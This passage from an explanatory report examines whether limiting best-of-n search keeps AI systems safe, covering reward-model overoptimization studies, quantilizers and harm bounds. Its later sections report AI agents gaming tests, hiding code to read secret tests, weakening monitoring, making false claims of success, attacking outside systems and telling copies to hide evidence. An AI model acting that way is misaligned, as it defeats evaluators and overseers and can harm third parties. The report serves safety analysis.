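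High-scoring wrong programs were typically about 13% longer than other wrong programs, slightly more likely to be valid Python and more likely to come with an explanation. These are only correlations, and the result also depended on which language model wrote the programs. Eurus's top four were 13 points better than average for programs by Llama 3 8B and 13 points worse for programs by Claude 3 Haiku.

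Gui and colleagues then checked whether a developer could predict these failures. They split each pair's prompts in half. If the top four answers were worse than average in one half, they chose the best search size for that half and tested it on the other. For the six bad pairs, limiting the search to this size raised accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32.

Gui and colleagues also tested three warning signs by pairing a case where a limit helped with one where it didn't, and counting how often the first got the higher risk rating. This happened 98% of the time using the share of correct answers in the top four, and 97% using ordinary ranking accuracy. Using the spread of the top scores, which needs no labels, it happened 36% of the time, no better than chance. This spread is not the κ of Best-of-Tails, which they couldn't test because their scores had no fixed maximum, but the result is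 a reason to be wary of warnings based on scores alone.

A separate experiment used 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. When the reward model Tulu-3 8B saw both the question and the answer, accuracy peaked at 64 candidates and did not clearly fall after that. When it saw only the answer, accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and was 6.0 points lower at 256.

The unfamiliar format of the answer-only version may have caused much of the fall. That version removed the question, which a reward model may need to judge an answer, but it also presented the answer as if the user had written it. In a control experiment, the researchers restored the normal format and replaced the question with a note that it was missing. The peak moved to 96 and the clear fall disappeared.

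### Why the two preprints give different impressions

Yano and colleagues report that the conditions for reward hacking hold in 71% of cases, while Gui and colleagues find a clear rise and fall in average accuracy in one pair out of 65. The results differ mostly because Yano and colleagues predict what an unlimited search would do on individual problems if scores are normally distributed, whereas Gui and colleagues look for a statistically clear fall in average accuracy by 32 candidates.

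Averaging hides failures, because accuracy can collapse on a few problems while improving on the rest. Small candidate pools can hide them too. In the table above, even the hacking cases had lost almost nothing by 256 candidates, so a study that stopped at 32 would have missed them. Both preprints usually find that average accuracy rises over the range they tested.

The choice of models probably also matters, but it doesn't explain the difference in any simple way. Yano and colleagues used recent, highly ranked reward models and still found many cases with a wider spread for incorrect answers. Gui and colleagues included several older reward models, which performed well on most tasks and badly on code. The two preprints have one reward model in common, the 4-billion-parameter Skywork. Average accuracy with this model did not clearly fall in either preprint, up to 256 candidates on Gui and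 colleagues' mathematics problems and up to 8,192 on Yano and colleagues' wider set.

### Invisible tails

Larger pools would narrow the disagreement, but no pool can settle what a still larger search would do. To see why, let Q(u) be the expected true value of a candidate whose score beats a fraction u of the base distribution. The winner's rank has density n·u^(n−1), as in the section on KL divergence, so

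winner's expected value = ∫ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du, from u = 0 to 1

Adding one more candidate changes this by

∫ u^n · (1 − u) dQ(u)

The factor u^n is the chance that all n earlier candidates are below rank u, and 1 − u is the chance that the new one is above it. Their product is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so whether one more candidate helps depends mainly on whether Q is still rising near the 1-in-n level. Accuracy can fall with more search only if Q falls somewhere.

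Now take two reward models whose curves Q are identical except in the top fraction δ of scores. Gui and colleagues prove in their "invisible tails" lemma that the winners' expected values differ by at most

R · (1 − (1 − δ)^n) ≤ R · n · δ

where R is the width of the range of true values. The proof takes one line, because the two models can differ only if the winner's rank is in the top δ, and the probability of that is 1 − (1 − δ)^n.

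If every answer in the top thousandth by score is wrong, this changes the accuracy of a search over 32 answers by at most 3.2 percentage points, which is easy to miss. With 3,000 answers, the winner comes from that top thousandth 95% of the time, so accuracy is 5% at best.

The same argument applies to any pool. If a developer tests searches of up to 10,000 candidates and can detect a one-percentage-point change in accuracy, the highest-scoring millionth of answers could all be wrong without the developer detecting it. A search of ten million would almost always return one of those answers. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extrapolating a rising accuracy curve beyond the size of the pool that produced it.

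This sets a minimum on how many candidates a developer must draw, but only a few of them need labels. To check a search over a million candidates, the developer can run it on 100 prompts and label only the top-scoring answer to each, though this means generating and scoring 100 million answers. Multilevel splitting, from the previous section, might reach the same scores with far fewer draws, because it can use the reward model's score to define its stages. But a run that moves towards one kind of high-scoring answer could miss another.

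## What the bounded-search objection has to assume

No sample of scores can show what a larger search would find, so anyone who relies on limited search to keep an AI system safe is making assumptions about candidates nobody has seen. The bounded-search objection contains two arguments that rest on different assumptions. The rarity argument is that harmful options are too rare for a limited search to come across. The mildness argument is that a limited search moves outcomes only a little from what is typical, so the chosen option can't be very bad.

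The rarity version has four premises:

1. A single draw from the base distribution is harmful with a very small probability p.
2. The number n counts every draw that influenced the choice, including draws made in training, and n is far smaller than 1/p.
3. The results of earlier draws don't change the distribution of later ones.
4. The system makes few enough decisions that a small risk in each one stays small in total.

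The mildness version has three:

5. The errors in the proxy score are light-tailed.
6. Bad candidates don't have wider errors than good ones.
7. Harm doesn't grow steeply with any unscored attribute that is correlated with the score.

### A bound that holds for any score

The rarity version has a sound core, which takes two lines to prove. The selected candidate is one of the n draws, so it can be harmful only if at least one draw is harmful. The probability of that is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual draws:

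P(the selected candidate is harmful) ≤ p + p + … + p = np

A similar argument covers the amount of harm. Let H be the average harm of a single draw, where harm is zero or more. The selected candidate does no more harm than all n candidates would do together, which gives

E[harm of the selected candidate] ≤ nH

The proof doesn't use the score, so both bounds hold even when errors are heavy-tailed, when errors depend on the true value, or when an adversary has designed the score to favour harmful candidates. The draws don't have to be independent, so near-duplicates don't invalidate the bounds. Each draw only needs to have the same probability of being harmful as a draw from the base distribution.

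Because these bounds are so general, they are often loose. In the earlier example of exponentially growing harm, a random candidate's average harm was 0.01. With a correlation of 0.6 between the harmful attribute and the score, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates does about 0.15 units of harm on average, while the bound is 1. For a billion candidates the bound is 10 million, which is too high to be reassuring.

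The bound has the same form as the "invisible tails" lemma of Gui and colleagues. This is a problem for the objection, because outputs too rare to turn up in a search of 1,000 candidates are also too rare to turn up in a test of 1,000. To be 95% confident that a best-of-1,000 search has at most a 1% chance of picking something harmful, a developer needs about 300,000 test draws with no failures.

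### Quantilizers

An agent can have the same guarantee built in. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such an agent, called a quantilizer. It ranks the actions in a base distribution by their expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), the base distribution could weight actions by how likely a person would be to take them.

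A quantilizer can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Its expected harm is therefore at most 10 times the base level when q is 0.1, and 100 times when q is 0.01. Best-of-n can make any action at most n times as likely, so the same bound holds with n in place of 1/q. No method with the same limit on this factor has a higher average score than a quantilizer. If scores are normally distributed, a random pick from the top 1% averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100.

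Quantilizers also show that the number of candidates a system looks at isn't always what matters. Suppose a program draws 10,000 candidates, each harmful with probability p, and picks one at random from the 100 with the highest scores. On average, 10,000p of the candidates are harmful. Even if all of them are in the top 100, each has only a 1 in 100 chance of being picked, so the program selects something harmful with probability at most 100p. If it always picked the highest-scoring candidate, the bound would be 100 times as high. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one.

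Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee for an agent whose score may overstate true value but never understates it. In this report's notation, with H now the average amount by which the score overstates true value in the base distribution, it is

expected true value ≥ expected score − H/q

The table works this out for standard normal scores and H = 0.01.

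| Fraction q | Average score | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a random draw) | 0 | −0.01 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.75 | 1.65 |
| 1 in 40 | 2.34 | 1.94 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.37 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is best near 1 in 40 and becomes worthless soon after 1 in 300, although the average score keeps rising down the table. A developer who watches only the score would have no reason to stop lowering q. To find the best q, the developer has to know H, and *Embedded Agency* raises the questions of how to estimate H and where a trusted base distribution would come from.

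Carey also proves that the guarantee disappears if the score can understate true value without limit. Suppose ordinary actions have hidden side effects worth +1,000 or −1,000 with equal probability. These average zero in the base distribution, but a quantilizer might keep the bad ones and lose the good ones. MIRI lists this among the design's weaknesses. *When to use quantilization* concludes that the method suits tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough, and where people have put everything important either into the score or into their own behaviour.

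Carey's experiments give modest support. He used three simulated games with faulty scores and recorded human play. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forward, but its score rewarded leaning forward. Agents that maximized the faulty score did badly on the real task in all three games, and quantilizers did better. But a quantilizer was clearly better than plain imitation of the human players only in the hopping game, and it was somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only game of the three in which the guarantee applied.

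### What counts as a draw

Most AI systems draw from a trained model, not from the distribution of things people do, and the training was itself a search. There are two consistent ways to apply the bound to such a system.

The objection goes wrong when it takes p, the base distribution's rate of harmful outputs, from before training and n, the number of candidates compared, from after it. If the base distribution is the finished model, n counts only the candidates compared in use, which may be three or even one, but p is the finished model's rate of harmful outputs, which training may have changed. If the base distribution is the model before training, p may really be tiny, but n has to include every trial in training.

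Counting the training trials isn't enough, because they are adaptive. If trial i is harmful with probability p_i, averaged over everything that might have happened before it, the bound becomes

P(any trial is harmful) ≤ p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n

When draws come from a fixed distribution, every term is p. In the earlier example of an exploit whose odds grew by 10% with each update, the sum passes 1 after 73 trials (one per update), whereas independent draws would take 10,000. The formula is still true, but applying it now requires knowing how the search changes each p_i, which the rarity version was meant to avoid.

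Rogero's overview for MIRI, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), collects evidence that training does raise these probabilities. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that, as they trained a version of the model o3, it increasingly favoured what the grader would reward when that conflicted with its instructions. In another case, OpenAI's agents spent over two months exploiting an internal software system during training, first to pass messages and later with administrator rights. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. MIRI has long argued that advanced AI is dangerous, so its selection of cases may not be neutral, but these two come from the developers' own work.

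The bound can also fail when harm lies in a combination of steps. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and is harmful only if it makes a particular ordinary choice at every step, and the base distribution makes that choice one time in ten. A random plan is then harmful with probability 10^(−20). If a system draws 100 complete plans and keeps the best, the bound is 10^(−18). But if it compares 100 options at each step, and the score favours the wrong one each time, it produces the harmful plan 99.9% of the time after looking at only 2,000 options. Each step would look unremarkable on its own. According to MIRI's summary, Taylor's quantilizers have a related problem in repeated games, because an allowance of 1/q for each move multiplies into an enormous allowance for the whole sequence.

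### A billion decisions

Even when p and n are both known and the draws aren't adaptive, the bound covers only one decision. Suppose p is one in a billion and each decision compares 1,000 candidates. The selected candidate is then harmful with probability at most one in a million. Over a billion decisions, the expected number of harmful choices could be as high as 1,000.

The system reaches this limit only if harmful candidates nearly always get the top score. If harm is unrelated to the score, each winner is as likely to be harmful as a random draw, and the expected number of harmful choices over a billion decisions is one. If harmful candidates score badly, the expected number is lower. So the number of harmful choices could be anything from almost none to 1,000, and the rarity version doesn't narrow that range.

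A billion decisions is a plausible number. According to Anthropic's summary of work by Jones and colleagues, a test may cover thousands of examples, while a model in use might process billions of queries every day.

Whether 1,000 harmful choices are acceptable depends on the harm. A company can apologize for 1,000 bad refunds, but if one harmful choice would be irreversible, the developer needs a small chance of even one over the system's lifetime. To keep that chance below 1% over a billion decisions with n = 1,000, p must be at most 10^(−14). Showing this by direct testing would take 3 × 10^14 outputs without a failure, so a developer who claims such a p is relying on extrapolation or on an argument about how the system works.

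### What the mildness version needs

The rarity bound is uninformative when np is 1 or more, for example when 5% of candidates have a defect and the search covers 100 candidates. The mildness version could help here, because it doesn't require bad candidates to be rare. In the earlier example with independent normal values and errors, even the highest-scoring of a million candidates was on average only 3.4 standard deviations better than a random one.

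But this version depends on all the factors that the rarity bound can ignore. If errors are heavy-tailed, a small search doesn't guarantee a moderate score. A candidate with an enormous error is also usually atypical in other ways, as were the answers full of "the" in Kwa and colleagues' training experiment.

Wider errors for bad candidates are a more serious problem, because they can make the winner worse than a random pick even when every distribution is normal. Yano and colleagues' measurements suggest that bad candidates often do have wider errors, although average accuracy still rose over the range they tested.

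*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives a reason to expect uneven errors in plans as well as answers. Complicated plans are likely to have larger effects on the world, good or bad, and are harder to evaluate. Suppose half of all plans are complicated, and their values and errors are both three times as spread out as those of simple plans. The highest-scoring of 100 plans is almost always a complicated one. It is still a good choice on average, but the chooser's uncertainty about its true value is three times as large as for a simple plan, so the outcome is no longer close to typical.

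The last premise is about attributes that nobody scores, so a developer can't check it by looking at the scores, as the earlier example of exponentially growing harm showed.

The mildness version is therefore much weaker than the other version as a general argument. It may be true of a particular reward model and kind of task, but someone has to show that in each case.

### How often current agents cheat

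The rarity version can still succeed if p is small. AI agents are language models that run commands and use tools. In 2026, researchers have published many measurements of how often these agents break a task's rules to get a better result. Most of this behaviour isn't catastrophic, but it counts as an exploit.

METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software, but didn't publish a percentage. In some tasks the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. METR doesn't consider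 any of its figures for the model robust.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives rates of attempted cheating in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated system within stated limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any attempt to go outside those limits as cheating. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. A second language model searched the records for attempts, so the figures are lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the numbers for each model.

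Two other sources cover different settings. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the code that evaluates the result. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Transluce) examined 8,600 records of real coding sessions, some public and some Transluce's own.

| Setting | What counts | Rate |
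|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber tests, five models | Attempted cheating, per run | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| Thaman's tasks, 13 models | Exploits | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| An early version of METR's MirrorCode tasks, as reported by Rogero | Attempted cheating by Claude Opus 4.6 | about 80% |
| Real coding sessions in the public SWE-chat data | Severe weakening of monitoring or review without permission | 1.9% |
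| The same sessions | Severe false or misleading claims of success | 1.8% |

At AISI's rates, ten independent runs include at least one attempt to cheat 56 to 78% of the time. Attempts may fail, but the bound np is close to 1 or above it, so limiting the search to ten runs offers no protection against this kind of behaviour. Each run is also a small adaptive search with its own hidden n, rather than a single draw, because the agent tries something, reads the result and tries something else.

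Keeping only successful runs can further raise the share of exploits. Rogero cites an audit by the coding company Cursor, which had a model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a software benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as cases where Claude had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. A developer who kept only the successes would have collected mostly exploits without comparing any candidates.

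The rates vary too much for any one of them to serve as p for AI agents in general. Evaluators choose difficult tasks, and METR notes that prompt wording can change how often a model cheats. AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that training methods, including alignment training, have a large influence. Thaman also found large differences between training styles. This means developers can lower p, but a score of 0% on one benchmark is only limited reassurance, since Rogero reports that models that behave well on Thaman's standard tasks may start to exploit harder versions.

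### What a defender can reply

A defender of the objection can fairly reply that these exploits are ordinary. A student with access to the answer key might do the same, and looking at a hidden test is much less harmful than flooding a workshop. Each level of harm has its own p, so a 10% rate of cheating is little evidence of the rate of catastrophes. This reply is correct, but it replaces a claim about search with a claim about p for severe harm, and nobody has a good estimate of that p.

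There are also signs that the levels aren't cleanly separated. When AISI misconfigured a test so that it was impossible to solve, the model tried to get into AISI's own systems by writing and running code on an outside internet service. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. In another set of tests, in July 2026, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts, according to its technical paper as quoted by Willison (2026). The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, so the count doesn't apply to ordinary use. The same month, according to Rogero, OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on their tests. Most people would have called that an extreme method for such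 an ordinary goal.

A stronger reply is that people notice such behaviour and correct it. METR finds it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was overt, because OpenAI's monitoring would then probably catch something worse. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.) AISI reviews the records of its published evaluations by hand and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated the results. The bound can also account for detection. If 10% of runs contain an exploit and reviewers catch 99% of them, 0.1% of runs contain an undetected exploit.

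That rate is low enough for a few runs, but over 1,000 runs there is a 63% chance of at least one exploit that reviewers would miss. If the developer keeps sampling until a run passes review on a task that honest work can't solve, the run that passes will contain such an exploit. The bound also assumes that the share of exploits reviewers miss stays at 1%, which METR itself doubts. METR would be more worried by a future model with much less visible misconduct, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported cases in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

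Attempts to correct cheating have also had mixed results. Rogero finds general agreement that making tests harder to exploit reduces cheating. Asking for honesty is less effective. In METR tests from 2025, the cheating rate was 80% both with and without the instruction "Please do not cheat."

The defender's remaining reply is that a language model first learns to imitate text written by people, who hardly ever propose turning the universe into smiling faces. If the base distribution inherits that rarity, the strangest plans may be so improbable that no feasible number of independent draws would produce one. This is the best argument for a tiny p and the idea behind giving a quantilizer a human base distribution.

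The argument protects only against things that people rarely do. Fraud, sabotage and self-deception are all common in human behaviour, as Wei Dai's remark about cults suggests. The argument also applies only to the model that imitates people, before any training on a proxy score. A developer could keep the protection by drawing complete plans from that model and limiting how many it chooses from. If such a plan is harmful one time in a million, the best of 100 is harmful at most one time in 10,000. The developer would then have to give up whatever abilities further training would add, or measure p again after that training.
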